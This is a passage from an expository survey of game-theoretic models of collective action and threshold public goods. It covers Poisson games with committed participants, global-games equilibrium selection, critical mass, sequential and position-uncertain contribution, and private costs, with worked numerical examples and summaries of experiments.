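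In Huberman and Glance's simulation, ten opportunists with a horizon of 10 periods were willing to contribute when they saw between two and eight contributors. With no delay and p at 0.95, the number of contributors stayed close to eight, usually moving by no more than one. With p at 0.99 and a delay of one period, which is the average time between a player's reviews, the number swung widely. Players keep joining after the number has passed eight because they still see an earlier, lower number. Once they see the high number, they stop contributing, and players continue to stop even after the real number has fallen below eight.

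With a horizon of 5.5 periods, the same players will contribute only when they see four, five or six contributors. Huberman and Glance gave them a delay of four periods, set p at 0.9, and found that the group alternated between long spells with almost no cooperation and long spells of irregular swings, which they describe as chaotic. An average over the whole run would not describe either kind of spell.

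More error dampens these swings, because players who misjudge the group in different ways no longer react together. Diversity has the same effect. Huberman and Glance write that delays rule out sustained cooperation, but their results support this only for opportunists with long delays and fairly accurate information. They recommend that organisations work in small units whose members quickly learn how much the whole has produced. For bandwagon players, the small units would matter much more than the quick information.

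## An uncertain number of players, some of them committed: when large groups must cooperate

In *Group size as selection device*, De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni (2026) study groups whose members do not know how large the group is, and in which a few members will take part whatever the others do. If members expect the group to be large enough, the only equilibrium is for everyone who is free to choose to take part. This is the opposite of Huberman and Glance's result for a different kind of group, in which every new member makes cooperation harder to sustain.

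The main example is a new online platform for conversation in a foreign language. A few enthusiasts will subscribe regardless, and a few sceptics never will. The rest are undecided and will subscribe if they are likely enough to find someone to talk to. An undecided person gets a payoff of 0.6 by staying out. Subscribing gives 1 if at least one other person subscribes and 0 if nobody else does, so the threshold k is 2.

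This is a stag hunt, because people who stay out cannot use the platform. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) points out that a threshold public good also becomes a stag hunt if the group can exclude non-contributors. Nobody can then free-ride, and an extra contributor never makes contributing less attractive.

### Games with a random number of players

De Sinopoli and colleagues treat the platform as a Poisson game, in which the number of people follows a Poisson distribution. Myerson (1998) introduced these games in *Population uncertainty and Poisson games*. Each person is an enthusiast (a committed participant) with probability r, a sceptic with probability s and undecided with probability p. In the example, r and s are both 1/7 and p is 5/7. At first, everyone knows the expected size, μ, which is the average number of people. It includes the enthusiasts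 and the sceptics, whereas the n of earlier sections counts only people who can choose.

Two features of the Poisson distribution make the game easy to solve. First, if a fraction τ of people subscribe, the number of subscribers also follows a Poisson distribution, with an average of μτ. Second, a person in the game expects to meet μ others rather than μ − 1. People are more likely to find themselves in a large game than in a small one, so being in the game is evidence that it is large. With a Poisson distribution, this evidence raises the expected number of players by exactly one, which offsets not counting oneself.

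The undecided people know nothing that distinguishes one of them from another, so they must all follow the same strategy. This rules out equilibria in which two particular people contribute, although such equilibria exist in Palfrey and Rosenthal's game at every group size above the threshold.

The average number of other subscribers is μτ, and the chance that there is at least one is 1 − e^(−μτ). This chance equals 0.6 when μτ is ln 2.5, or about 0.916. An undecided person therefore subscribes if μτ is above 0.916 and stays out if it is below.

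### Three ranges of expected size

Subscribing is most attractive when every other undecided person subscribes. Six-sevenths of the people then subscribe, so the average number of other subscribers is 6μ/7, which is less than 0.916 if μ is below 1.07. In that range, staying out is better even in this case, so it is the only equilibrium.

In the least favourable case, only the enthusiasts subscribe, and the average is μ/7, which is more than 0.916 if μ is above 6.41. Subscribing is then better even if every other undecided person stays out, so it is the only equilibrium.

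When the expected size is between 1.07 and 6.41, an undecided person does best by making the same choice as the other undecided people, so there is one equilibrium in which they all subscribe and another in which none of them do. In a third equilibrium, each undecided person subscribes with a probability that makes the average number of subscribers 0.916. At an expected size of 3, this probability is about 23%. This equilibrium is unstable, because if people became slightly more likely to subscribe, every undecided person would do better by subscribing.

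The upper boundary is 0.916/r, the expected group size at which committed participants alone supply an average of 0.916 subscribers. If 1% of people are committed, non-cooperation remains an equilibrium up to an expected size of about 92, and if 0.1% are, up to about 916. If r is zero, there is no upper boundary. Someone who expects every undecided person to stay out then expects an empty platform, even if a million people have heard of it, so no group size passes the lone-contributor test.

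At the upper boundary, an expected size of 6.41, there is a 60% chance that at least one enthusiast is present. In critical mass theory, too, a larger group is more likely to contain a starter, but the others have to see that person act. Here everyone chooses simultaneously, and the chance that an enthusiast is present is enough to make the undecided people subscribe. Just above the boundary, although there may be no enthusiast, all the undecided people subscribe, so each of them has a 99.6% chance that at least one other person does too.

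De Sinopoli and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a protest that may turn into a riot. A few activists will riot in any case, and the police lose control if enough others join them. Rioters gain if the police lose control and are arrested if they do not, while people who do not riot get nothing either way. The undecided demonstrators join the riot if they expect the protest to be large enough. De Sinopoli and colleagues call this an "emboldening effect" of group size.

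As in critical mass theory, the advantage of size disappears if the threshold grows in proportion to the group. If subscribing were worthwhile only when a tenth of the group subscribed, a committed 1% would be too few in any large group.

### If people who stay out also benefit

Excluding non-contributors from the benefit matters just as much. Suppose the good is public, as in Palfrey and Rosenthal's game, and requires two contributors, and each contribution costs 20% of the benefit. If the number of contributors follows a Poisson distribution, contributing is worthwhile only if the average number of other contributors is between about 0.26 and 2.54.

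If one person in seven is committed, the average number of committed participants falls in this range when the expected group size is between 1.8 and 17.8. Non-cooperation is not an equilibrium at those sizes, because an undecided person who expects no other undecided person to contribute gains by contributing.

Above 17.8, non-cooperation is again an equilibrium, and now the only one. The committed participants will probably provide the good by themselves, and each further contributor makes it even less likely that another is needed. The group usually gets the good, but no one who is free to choose contributes. In a large group with committed participants, non-cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium unless the group can exclude those who stay out, in which case it is not an equilibrium at all.

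### Slightly different estimates of the expected size

When the expected size μ is between 1.07 and 6.41, the model so far allows both outcomes. De Sinopoli and colleagues narrow them to one by dropping the assumption that everyone knows μ. Instead, μ is drawn uniformly from an interval that extends below 1.07 and above 6.41, and each person receives a private estimate of it. The errors in these estimates are independent and uniformly distributed between −ε and ε, where ε is small.

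De Sinopoli and colleagues prove that this game has only one equilibrium, except that a player whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff can either subscribe or stay out. Every other undecided player subscribes if their estimate is above the cutoff and stays out if it is below.

The argument comes from the theory of global games. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) defines a global game as one in which chance selects the payoffs from a range of possible games and each player observes the selected game with some error. The paper shows that in games with two players and two actions, each player has only one reasonable choice when the errors are nearly zero. In a two-person stag hunt like the platform, that choice is to join if the safe payoff is below 0.5. The platform's potential subscribers, however, are unsure about the size of the group rather than the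 payoffs.

Suppose ε is 0.1. Someone with an estimate of 6.6 knows that the expected size is at least 6.5, and so subscribes whatever the other undecided people do. Someone with an estimate of 6.3 would not subscribe if only the enthusiasts did. But there is about a one in four chance that at least one other undecided person has an estimate above 6.41 and will subscribe. This raises the chance that someone else subscribes from 59% to about 70%, which makes subscribing worthwhile. People with slightly lower estimates can then count on those at 6.3 to subscribe, and so on down. People with estimates well below 1.07 certainly stay out, which discourages those with slightly higher estimates, and so on up to the cutoff, where the two chains of reasoning meet.

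The possibility of a group of seven affects even people who are almost sure that the expected size is 3, because they have to consider what others might think. Someone with an estimate of 3 knows that nobody else's estimate is above 3.2. But a person at 3.2 would think that somebody might be at 3.4, and a person at 3.4 would think that somebody might be at 3.6. After 18 steps the chain passes 6.41. If the platform published the expected size for everybody to see, the chain would never begin and both equilibria would return, so sharing more accurate information would make the outcome less predictable.

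### Why the switch comes at about two people

The cutoff depends on what a person whose estimate equals it believes about the others. That person knows the expected size almost exactly but has no idea whether their own estimate is high or low relative to the others'. If there are y other undecided people, the number with higher estimates is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to y, so each has a probability of 1/(y + 1).

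This follows from the uniform errors. Let u be the chance that any given other person has a higher estimate. For the person at the cutoff, u is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Averaging over all values of u makes the number of others with higher estimates equally likely to be anything from 0 to y.

The person at the cutoff will be alone on the platform if there are no enthusiasts and no undecided person has a higher estimate. The first has a probability of e^(−rμ). The second is the average of 1/(y + 1) over the Poisson distribution of y, which works out at (1 − e^(−pμ))/(pμ). As the errors become very small, the cutoff therefore approaches the value of μ that solves

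1 − e^(−rμ) · (1 − e^(−pμ))/(pμ) = v,

where v is the safe payoff. At an expected size of 2, there is a 75% chance that no enthusiast is present and a 53% chance that no undecided person has a higher estimate. The chance of being alone is the product of the two, or 40%, and the chance of company is 60%, which just matches the safe payoff. The switching size, at which the selected equilibrium changes from staying out to joining, is therefore about 2.

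De Sinopoli and colleagues also calculate how changing one feature of the example affects the switching size. The boundaries in the table follow from the same formulas as before.

| Version of the platform | Only staying out below | Only joining above | Switching size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.07 | 6.41 | 2.00 |
| Safe payoff of 0.7 | 1.40 | 8.43 | 2.71 |
| Enthusiasts are 2/7 of people, undecided 4/7 | 1.07 | 3.21 | 1.67 |
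| Two other subscribers needed | 2.36 | 14.16 | 4.44 |

In all four versions, the switching size is much closer to the lower boundary than to the upper one, so the selection favours cooperation at most sizes where both outcomes are equilibria. But it does not always favour the better outcome for the group. At an expected size of 1.9, every undecided player stays out and gets 0.6, although each would have an 80% chance of getting 1 if they all subscribed.

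A similar calculation works for a group whose size everyone knows, if the players are slightly unsure about the payoffs instead. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, van Damme and Carlsson extend their argument to stag hunts with any number of players. A player at the cutoff again treats every number of other joiners, from 0 to n − 1, as equally likely. The chance that at least k − 1 others join is (n − k + 1)/n, and players join if this is greater than v.

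With a safe payoff of v = 0.6, this rule selects joining in every group of three or more if k = 2. If the threshold is half the group, it selects joining in a group of eight, where the chance is 62.5%, but not in a group of twelve, where it is 58.3%. If everyone has to join, the chance is 1/n, so the rule doesn't select joining in any group of two or more. Increasing group size therefore favors joining under this rule if the threshold is fixed, but discourages it if the threshold grows in proportion to the group.

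### When one person can ruin it for everyone

Growth has the opposite effect when each new member could spoil the outcome for the rest. Kalai (2023), in *Contagious Strategies Implement Confession in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, describes ten people accused of a joint crime. The prosecutor privately offers each a choice between confessing and denying. If all ten deny, the court declares them innocent and each gets a payoff of 1. If anyone confesses, the confessors go free with a payoff of 0, and the deniers go to prison for five years, with a payoff of −5.

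For the accused, denying is the cooperative choice, and it succeeds only if nobody confesses. In a group of ten, everyone denying is an equilibrium, and so is everyone confessing. A suspect should deny only if the chance that somebody else confesses is below one in six. This means the other suspect in a pair must be more than 83% likely to deny, while each of the nine others in a group of ten must be about 98% likely to deny.

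De Sinopoli and colleagues adapt this example to a random number of suspects. The committed people who matter are now those who will confess in any case. If they make up 1% of suspects and the payoffs are Kalai's, it stops being an equilibrium for all the others to deny when the expected group size reaches about 18, because the chance that at least one committed person confesses is then one in six. In larger groups, everyone confesses. If the suspects also have slightly different estimates of the expected size, they switch to confessing at a much smaller size. A suspect at the cutoff assumes that those with higher estimates will confess, and in the selected equilibrium a suspect confesses whenever they expect more than about 0.37 others, which in practice includes almost any group.

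Kalai and Kalai (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Beyond Dominance and Nash*, using a measure that requires neither noise nor committed players. They define the critical mass of an equilibrium as the smallest number of players who must keep to it for it to remain the best choice for everybody, whatever the rest do. (Oliver and Marwell use the same term for the few large contributors in a group.) The group size minus the critical mass is the number of departures the equilibrium can withstand.

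With ten suspects, universal denial has a critical mass of ten and withstands no departures, since a single confession makes everyone else want to confess. Universal confession has a critical mass of two and withstands eight departures, since a suspect does better to deny only when the other nine all deny. With twenty suspects, confession would withstand eighteen departures and denial still none. Kalai therefore finds it unsurprising that prosecutors prefer cases with many conspirators.

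The same measure favours cooperation in a large stag hunt with a fixed threshold. Universal joining has a critical mass of k, so it withstands n − k departures, while universal refusal withstands only k − 2 people joining. If everyone knew that 100 people could join the platform, joining would withstand 98 departures, while staying out would withstand none.

Kalai and Kalai also show how a government might change the critical mass of a rebellion among 100,000 citizens. Suppose it jails one rebel at random for a day. Rebels who escape jail gain 2, and the one who is jailed loses 1. A second rebel is then enough to make rebelling worthwhile, so universal rebellion has a critical mass of two. If the government instead jails up to 100 rebels for a year, and each of them loses 365, rebelling is worthwhile only when at least 18,350 people do it. That is 18% of the citizens, but it would be less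 than 2% of a population of a million if the government still jailed at most 100 rebels.

Critical mass measures how well an equilibrium withstands departures, but does not show that any equilibrium disappears. It also does not depend on how much the players stand to lose, a limitation that Kalai and Kalai acknowledge and say the standard equilibrium concepts share. If suspects who denied the crime lost only 0.01 instead of 5 when somebody confessed, the critical masses would still be ten and two. But a suspect who thought every number of denials among the other nine equally likely would have a 10% chance of gaining 1 and a 90% chance of losing 0.01, and would deny. The two approaches give the same result in Kalai's original example because the prison sentence is long.

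### How much depends on the committed participants

When everybody knows the expected size, committed participants remove the non-cooperative equilibrium by themselves, at a size inversely proportional to their share. When people have private estimates, committed participants only have to start the downward chain of reasoning, so their share can be very small without much effect on the switching size. If enthusiasts and sceptics each make up 1% of people, the upper boundary is about 92, but the switching size is only 2.21. As both shares approach zero, the upper boundary rises without limit while the switching size approaches 2.23.

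This result holds only if the interval from which the expected size is drawn extends beyond the upper boundary. With 1% committed participants, it must include sizes above 92. Suppose the platform is for residents of a village, and everybody knows that the expected size cannot exceed 50. Then no estimate is high enough to make anyone subscribe because of the enthusiasts alone. The downward chain never starts, and it is an equilibrium for all undecided people to stay out at every possible estimate.

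The chain of reasoning can also be implausibly long, because each round lowers the cutoff by less than 2ε. With errors of up to 0.1, it takes more than 20 rounds to get from 6.41 to 2, and more than 440 to get from 92 to 2.21. People might learn to use a cutoff from experience instead, but those who play only once would have to reason through more rounds than most people can. Ioannou and Makris (2019), in *An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, suggest that limited depth of reasoning may explain how their subjects behaved in games with uncertain payoffs or an uncertain number of players.

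The chain can also start without committed participants. In van Damme and Carlsson's games, it can start because the payoffs might make joining worthwhile even alone. Someone who thought the platform might offer lessons to a lone subscriber could play the same part as an enthusiast. The theory requires some possible situation in which an undecided person would join without relying on any other undecided person.

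### How much depends on the uniform prior

Because all expected sizes are assumed to be equally likely, people can't infer from their estimates how those estimates rank among everyone's. If large sizes were much rarer than small ones, someone with a high estimate would suspect that it was too high and that most other people had lower ones. That person would expect fewer others to subscribe, and the switching size would rise.

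The assumption of a uniform distribution matters less as the errors shrink, because any smooth distribution is almost flat over a short interval. De Sinopoli and colleagues show that their game is equivalent to a standard global game with a large population, where a smooth distribution is enough for the usual argument as the errors vanish. Frankel (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection in Participation Games*, likewise says that a uniform prior greatly simplifies the analysis but is not essential.

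The assumption that errors are independent is harder to drop. If everyone relied on the same newspaper's estimate, they would all make the same error and know what everyone else believed. Both outcomes could then be equilibria again at intermediate group sizes. Carlsson and van Damme illustrate how different forms of uncertainty about payoffs can select very different outcomes. For games with any number of players and actions, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner prove that a single outcome remains as the noise vanishes, but that fine details of the noise may determine which one.

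Frankel examines seven rival theories of how people choose between two equilibria, including global games, and shows that in each, players act as if they held some fixed belief about the proportion of others who will join. This belief may be quite unlike what actually happens. Applying five of these beliefs to the undecided people gives the following switching sizes for the platform. In the last two columns, enthusiasts and sceptics are equally rare.

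| Belief about the other undecided people | 1/7 committed | 1% committed | Almost none committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All will join | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Half will join | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| Every proportion is equally likely | 2.00 | 2.21 | 2.23 |
| All or none will join, at even odds | 2.59 | 22.3 | no limit |
| None will join | 6.41 | 91.6 | no limit |

The third row is the global-games belief. The second comes from an evolutionary theory in which people usually switch to the more successful action but occasionally make mistakes. The fourth comes from another evolutionary theory, in which random shocks also affect how many people take each action. The first and last rows are rules of thumb, one optimistic and one pessimistic.

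Under each of these beliefs, a large enough group with some committed participants cooperates. But the committed share has little effect on the switching size only if people expect at least some of the undecided to join. Someone who thinks it equally likely that all or none of the undecided will join sees at most a 50% chance that another undecided person will join, which is not enough to justify giving up a safe payoff of 0.6. The chance that a committed person is present has to make up the difference, and if 1% of people are committed, that requires an expected group size of about 22.

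## Choosing in turn: what players gain or lose by seeing earlier moves

The platform's potential subscribers all choose at once, so each has to guess what the others will do. When people choose one after another, each can see the earlier choices and may be able to predict the later ones. In some threshold games, choosing in turn rules out non-cooperation in groups of any size, even when no participants are committed and no one makes mistakes.

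### Three neighbours in a fixed order

Suppose there are only three neighbours and the track is mended only if all of them work (n = k = 3), with the same benefit of 10 and cost of 4 as before. This is a stag hunt, so if they choose simultaneously, everyone working and everyone refusing are both equilibria.

Now suppose they choose in a fixed order, see every earlier choice and cannot back out. Such a game can be solved by backward induction, which starts with the last player. If the first two neighbours have worked, the third works too, because working gives 6 and refusing gives 0. If either has refused, the third also refuses, because the track can no longer be mended. The second neighbour can predict this, so if the first has worked, the second works and gets 6 instead of 0. The first neighbour can predict both replies, and so works.

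All three players planning to refuse whatever happens is still a Nash equilibrium. But under that plan the third neighbour would refuse even after the other two had worked, giving up a payoff of 6. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such plans because it requires each player's plan to be the best one from every point in the game, including points the players never reach. The only subgame-perfect outcome here is for everyone to work.

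The same reasoning applies to any finite group in which everybody prefers joint action. The first player passes the lone-contributor test because contributing first leads all the others to contribute. This requires contributions to be irrevocable. If the neighbours only promised to work and later decided simultaneously whether to turn up, everyone working and no one working would both be equilibria again.

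The first player in a long queue also has to rely on many other people. Suppose each person who intends to work has a 1% chance of falling ill. The first player works only if the chance that all the others turn up is above 40%. That chance is 40.1% in a group of 92 and 39.7% in a group of 93, so a 1% risk of illness is enough to bring back a group size above which nobody contributes.

Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether an industry can get stuck with an obsolete technical standard because each firm values compatibility with the rest. They found that this cannot happen if the firms have identical preferences and complete information, meaning that each knows what the others want, because a firm that switches early can then count on the others to follow.

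### When the group can spare some of its members

If the group needs only some of its members to contribute, the early players free-ride. When five neighbours need three contributors, the first two refuse because they know the last three will then contribute. Each of those three is pivotal, since nobody has contributed yet and no other players remain. In a group of 50 with the same threshold, the first 47 would refuse and the last three would contribute.

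In general, a player contributes only if the number of contributions still missing equals the number of players left. In every group of k or more, the players get the good, and non-cooperation is not a subgame-perfect outcome. When the same neighbours choose simultaneously and cannot take on different roles, a group of five is too large for any cooperation. Moving in turn solves their problem by determining who has to work, but the result is unfair because the first two players get 10 each and the last three get 6 each.

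Moving in turn can also reduce what a group provides if the good has no threshold. Varian (1994) showed this for players who choose how much to give, as Anwar and Georgalos (2023) explain in *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game*. Suppose two neighbours, Ann and Ben, both care about the total number of trees planted. Ann would plant six if nobody else planted any, and Ben would plant four. If they choose simultaneously, Ann plants six and Ben plants none. But if Ann chooses first, she can plant none and leave Ben to plant four, which she may prefer to planting six herself.

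In experiments on threshold goods, groups do better when players take turns. In *Provision of Step-Level Public Goods*, Erev and Rapoport (1990) tested groups of five that needed three contributors, as in the neighbours' example. Groups got the good significantly more often when people chose in turn and knew all the earlier choices than when they chose privately and simultaneously.

In a second experiment, Erev and Rapoport told players about only some of the earlier choices. Groups did better when players learned how many people had refused than when they learned how many had contributed. Backward induction suggests that this is because a player who knows that two of the five have refused can work out that everyone else must contribute, while a player who knows only that one person has contributed cannot tell how many have yet to choose.

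People do not always accept the unequal division that backward induction predicts. In Normann and Rau's (2015) *Simultaneous and Sequential Contributions to Step-level Public Goods*, pairs had to reach a threshold together, and second movers often punished first movers who had given less than half the required amount. Even so, moving in turn improved both provision and payoffs.

### Firms that do not know what the others want

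Farrell and Saloner's reassuring result fails when firms have incomplete information about one another's preferences. A firm may then hesitate to switch first because it cannot be sure that anyone will follow. Each firm adopts what they call a bandwagon strategy. It switches immediately if it is very keen on the new standard, waits to see whether others switch if it is mildly keen, and otherwise keeps the old one. (This is a rule for acting, whereas Huberman and Glance's bandwagon expectations are beliefs about being copied.)

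In a simplified example of what can go wrong, two firms have two periods in which they can switch to a new standard. Each firm's gain from a joint switch is equally likely to be any value between −1 and 1, and only that firm knows it. A firm that switches alone gets 0.75 less than it would from a joint switch, and a firm that keeps the old standard gets 0.

In equilibrium, a firm switches in the first period if its gain is above 0.5. At a gain of 0.5, switching first yields 0.5 minus a 50% risk of losing 0.75, or 0.125 on average. Waiting also yields 0.125 on average, because there is a 25% chance that the other firm will switch first and make it worthwhile to follow. If both gains are between 0 and 0.5, each firm waits for the other and neither switches, which happens in a quarter of the cases in which both would gain from switching together. If the firms knew each other's gains, they would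 switch in all of those cases.

Farrell and Saloner call such a failure "excess inertia". Talking beforehand can prevent it when both firms want to switch, but may make it worse when their interests conflict. More players and more chances to join considerably change the effect of private costs, as the next section explains.

### When players choose when to move

In a fixed order, the last player has nobody to wait for, but players who can move whenever they like may each wait for someone else to go first. *Dynamic coordination games* (Gale, 1995) studies this problem for N firms that can each make one irreversible investment. In every period, the firms that have not yet invested decide simultaneously whether to do so. A firm's revenue rises with the proportion of firms that have invested, and a firm that invests well before the others makes a loss at first.

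In one equilibrium, all the firms invest immediately, which is best for everyone. But there are also equilibria with delay. Suppose investment becomes profitable only when 40 of 80 firms have invested, and the firms all plan to invest in period 40. If one of them invests in period 1 instead, the others cannot respond until period 2 and may still plan to wait until period 40, so the early investor would have paid sooner and gained nothing. Gale proves that such plans form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, with a delay that grows in proportion to N.

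In a large enough group, there can even be an equilibrium in which nobody ever invests. Suppose investing costs 4 and brings in nothing until at least half the firms have invested. The revenue from then on is worth 10 in total, and firms discount payoffs by 10% per period.

In a group of nine, which needs five investors, the others could respond to a first investment by waiting until period 10. The revenue would then be worth only 3.87 to the firm that paid 4 at the start, so no firm has a reason to go first. In a group of eight, which needs four, the others could not credibly wait that long, because one of them would gain by investing sooner. Investing first is therefore profitable, and non-cooperation is not a subgame-perfect equilibrium in groups of up to eight.

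Faster responses help firms cooperate. If the firms could respond ten times as quickly, non-cooperation would be an equilibrium only in groups of roughly 19 or more. Gale proves that for any fixed number of firms, delay disappears as the response time approaches zero. However short the response time, though, a large enough group can still fail to cooperate.

Larger groups do worse in Gale's model because the number of investors they need grows with N. If that number were fixed, adding firms would not lengthen the delay in the equilibrium with 80 firms. The result therefore applies to thresholds that are a proportion of the group, as in several of the models in which everyone chooses at once.

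The timing of revenue can matter as much as group size. Gale shows that if a government took away the revenue each firm earned in the period when it invested, but left investment profitable overall, all the firms would invest immediately, however many there were. A firm that invests first loses no revenue by being alone in that period, since it would have received none anyway, and the others have invested by the time its revenue begins.

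Delay is harder to avoid if the benefit from others' investments arrives a period late and players cannot coordinate perfectly. Gale considers firms that see only how many others have invested and that occasionally fail to invest when they mean to. Under these conditions, one firm's investment in a large group has little effect on what the others do next. Gale proves that prolonged delay is unavoidable once the group is large enough, for a broad class of equilibria in which existing investment never makes a firm worse off.

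Patience can also cause delay when players are unsure whether joint action will benefit them. In *Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games* (2026), players receive private signals and can either take a risky action at once or wait and decide in a second stage. If the signals are not too noisy, fewer players act in the first stage when players care more about future payoffs.

### What failure reveals about an unknown threshold

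*Leading by Example Among Equals* (Mutluer, 2024) models a social movement whose supporters do not know how many participants it needs. The supporters are identical and decide one at a time whether to join. They see all the earlier decisions and learn immediately if the movement succeeds. Success adds 1 to every supporter's payoff, and joining subtracts c, which is less than 1, from the payoff of the supporter who joins.

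If three people have joined and the movement has not succeeded, the next supporter learns that it needs at least four. A supporter who sees many participants may therefore become more willing to join, because low thresholds have been ruled out and each remaining one is more likely. But a large movement may also have less need for another participant than a small one does, which would make the supporter less willing to join.

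Backward induction gives a unique equilibrium, apart from ties. Suppose x people have joined without success when the last supporter decides. That supporter joins if the probability that the threshold is exactly x + 1, given that it is above x, is at least c. Knowing this, the second-to-last supporter also has one best choice in every situation, and so on back to the first. The early supporters stay out. If anyone joins, everyone after them joins too, until the movement succeeds or no supporters are left to decide.

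For example, suppose six supporters believe that the threshold is 2 with a probability of 70% and 4 with a probability of 30%.

| Cost of joining | Who is willing to join | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | the last four | 100% |
| 0.5 | the last two | 70% |
| 0.8 | the last four | 100% |

When joining costs 0.5, the last two supporters will join even if nobody else has, because together they have a 70% chance of success. A third supporter who joined before them could add at most 30 percentage points, which is not worth the cost.

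At a cost of 0.8, the last two supporters would not join on their own. But if two others had already joined without success, the last two would know that the threshold was 4 and that both of them were pivotal, so they would join. The third and fourth supporters therefore know that the movement will succeed if and only if they start it. Raising the cost makes success more likely because it stops the third and fourth supporters from leaving the work to the last two.

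Mutluer offers this as an explanation for why repression sometimes enlarges a movement. The effect depends on what supporters learn before everyone has decided. If they learned the threshold only afterwards, nobody would join at a cost of 0.8.

A larger group can also do better in this example. Two or three supporters cannot reach the higher threshold, and a 70% chance of success does not justify joining at a cost of 0.8, so non-cooperation is the only equilibrium. With four or more supporters, the movement always succeeds, and any who choose before the last four free ride.

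### Not knowing one's place in the queue

When the good is linear, seeing every earlier move does not help. Suppose the ten gardeners choose once each, in a known order. A gardener who works for a morning still gives up 1 and returns only 0.25 to each member, so the last gardener refuses whatever the others have done. The ninth therefore cannot influence anyone by working, and also refuses. The same reasoning applies to each earlier gardener, so nobody works.

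In *Cooperation in Social Dilemmas through Position Uncertainty*, Gallice and Monzón (2018) show that all ten may work if they do not know their places in the queue. Each gardener sees only what the previous one did, and works unless that person refused. Someone who has seen the previous gardener work is equally likely to be in any place from second to tenth, so on average five others have already worked.

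If this gardener works, all ten will work, and the gardener's payoff will be 10 × 0.25 − 1 = 1.5. If the gardener refuses, everyone later in the queue will also refuse, and the gardener will get an average of 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 from those who have already worked, so working is better. A gardener who knew they were in eighth place would refuse, because they would get 1.75 by refusing and only 1.5 by working.

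More generally, let r be the amount a contribution produces divided by its cost, which is 2.5 in the garden, and let m be the number of immediate predecessors each player sees. Full contribution is an equilibrium if

r ≥ 2(1 + (m − 1)/(n − m + 1)).

If each player sees one predecessor, r must be at least 2 in a group of any size. If each sees two, r must be at least 2.67 in a group of four, 2.22 in a group of ten and 2.02 in a group of a hundred. Unlike in simultaneous play, there is no upper limit on group size. A larger group dilutes each contribution, but it also gives a contributor more people to influence.

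Seeing only one predecessor creates a problem when r is high, because a player who has seen a refusal could get everyone later in the queue to contribute again by contributing. If players always did this, nobody would fear the consequences of refusing. Gallice and Monzón solve this with an equilibrium in which players who see a refusal contribute with a probability low enough that refusing is still risky.

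Full contribution can also survive if players have some idea of their position, but the good has to be more productive. Suppose each of ten players sees what two predecessors did. Without any signal of their own position, r must be at least 2.22. With a signal that is right half the time, r must be at least 3.64, and with one that is right nine times out of ten, at least 7.59.

These conditions allow full contribution but do not rule out other outcomes. If every gardener plans to refuse no matter what they see, one who works instead attracts no followers and loses 0.75. Universal refusal is therefore an equilibrium whenever r is below n, and it is the only equilibrium when r is below Gallice and Monzón's bound.

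Knowing their position in the order affects players in opposite ways in the two kinds of game. In the neighbours' threshold game, it guarantees cooperation because the last player will contribute when that contribution would meet the threshold. In the linear game, the last player never gains by contributing, so players cooperate only if they think they may not be last.

*Efficient Public Good Provision Between and Within Groups* (2024) extends the model to groups that choose in sequence. Members of each group choose simultaneously after seeing how much earlier groups contributed. One refusal makes all later groups refuse, so every member of a group is pivotal, as in a stag hunt. With twelve players, full contribution requires r to be at least 2 if they choose one at a time and each sees one predecessor. If they choose in groups and see one earlier group, r must be at least 3 for groups of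 three and at least 4 for groups of four. Two groups of six cannot sustain full contribution, because r would have to be 12, which would make contributing worthwhile even without followers.

Full contribution is harder to sustain in larger groups because a player who refuses can also free-ride on the other members of their own group, who have already decided to contribute. This setting also has several equilibria, including some in which players forgive refusals with different probabilities.

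Anwar and Georgalos tested the original model on 96 people, mostly students, in groups of four. Each person could contribute ten tokens or none, and r was 3. When people did not know their place in the order, they contributed an average of 6.8 tokens if they saw two predecessors' choices and 7.2 if they saw one. When they knew their place and saw two predecessors' choices, the average fell to 5.8, although the theory predicts that nobody contributes in that case.

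Hiding players' positions had an effect in the predicted direction, but most players did not reason as the model assumes. The model predicts that players who see one contribution and one refusal will refuse, yet they contributed about 78% of the time. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that about a quarter of their subjects followed the model's strategy. Most of the others always contributed or did so if they had seen anyone else contribute. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta, 2025) reports a later experiment with a multi-player prisoner's dilemma, in which about 30% behaved as the model predicts and most free-rode.

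## Private costs and very large groups

In Farrell and Saloner's model, two firms can both want a new standard and still keep the old one, because neither knows how much the other wants it. In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) study threshold games of any size in which each member knows their own cost of contributing but not anyone else's. They find that a very large group is almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail, depending on how fast the threshold rises as the group grows.

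### One chance to contribute

Suppose first that everyone chooses once, at the same time. The good gives every member a benefit v, and each member's cost is an independent draw from a distribution that runs from 0 to 1. In the examples below, all costs in that range are equally likely and v is 0.8 unless stated otherwise. A fifth of the members therefore have costs above the benefit and would never contribute.

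In a symmetric equilibrium, members contribute if their cost is below some cutoff c. A member whose cost equals the cutoff must be indifferent, so

c = v × (the probability that exactly k − 1 of the other n − 1 members contribute).

The game with known costs has a similar condition, but when costs are private, the cutoff also determines how many people contribute. With evenly spread costs, a cutoff of 0.1 means each member has a 10% chance of contributing.

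When the threshold is above 1, a cutoff of zero always satisfies the equation, so private costs alone do not rule out an equilibrium in which nobody contributes. The equation may also have positive solutions, and the highest of them gives the group its best chance of reaching the threshold. If two contributors are needed, that chance is 32% in a group of three, 68% in a group of ten and 94% in a group of 100.

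With private costs, extra members raise the chance of success in this example, whereas they reduce it when everyone has the same known cost. Each member becomes less willing to contribute as the group grows from three to 100, with the cutoff falling from 0.375 to 0.044. But the average number of contributors rises from 1.1 to 4.4, because a larger group contains more people whose costs are close to zero. Similarly, Oliver and Marwell's larger groups contain more people willing to make large gifts.

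### Where the cube root comes from

The threshold often rises with group size. For example, a petition in a large city may need more signatures than one in a village. Whether a large group can still succeed depends on how the share of members it needs and the chance that one member is pivotal change as the group grows.

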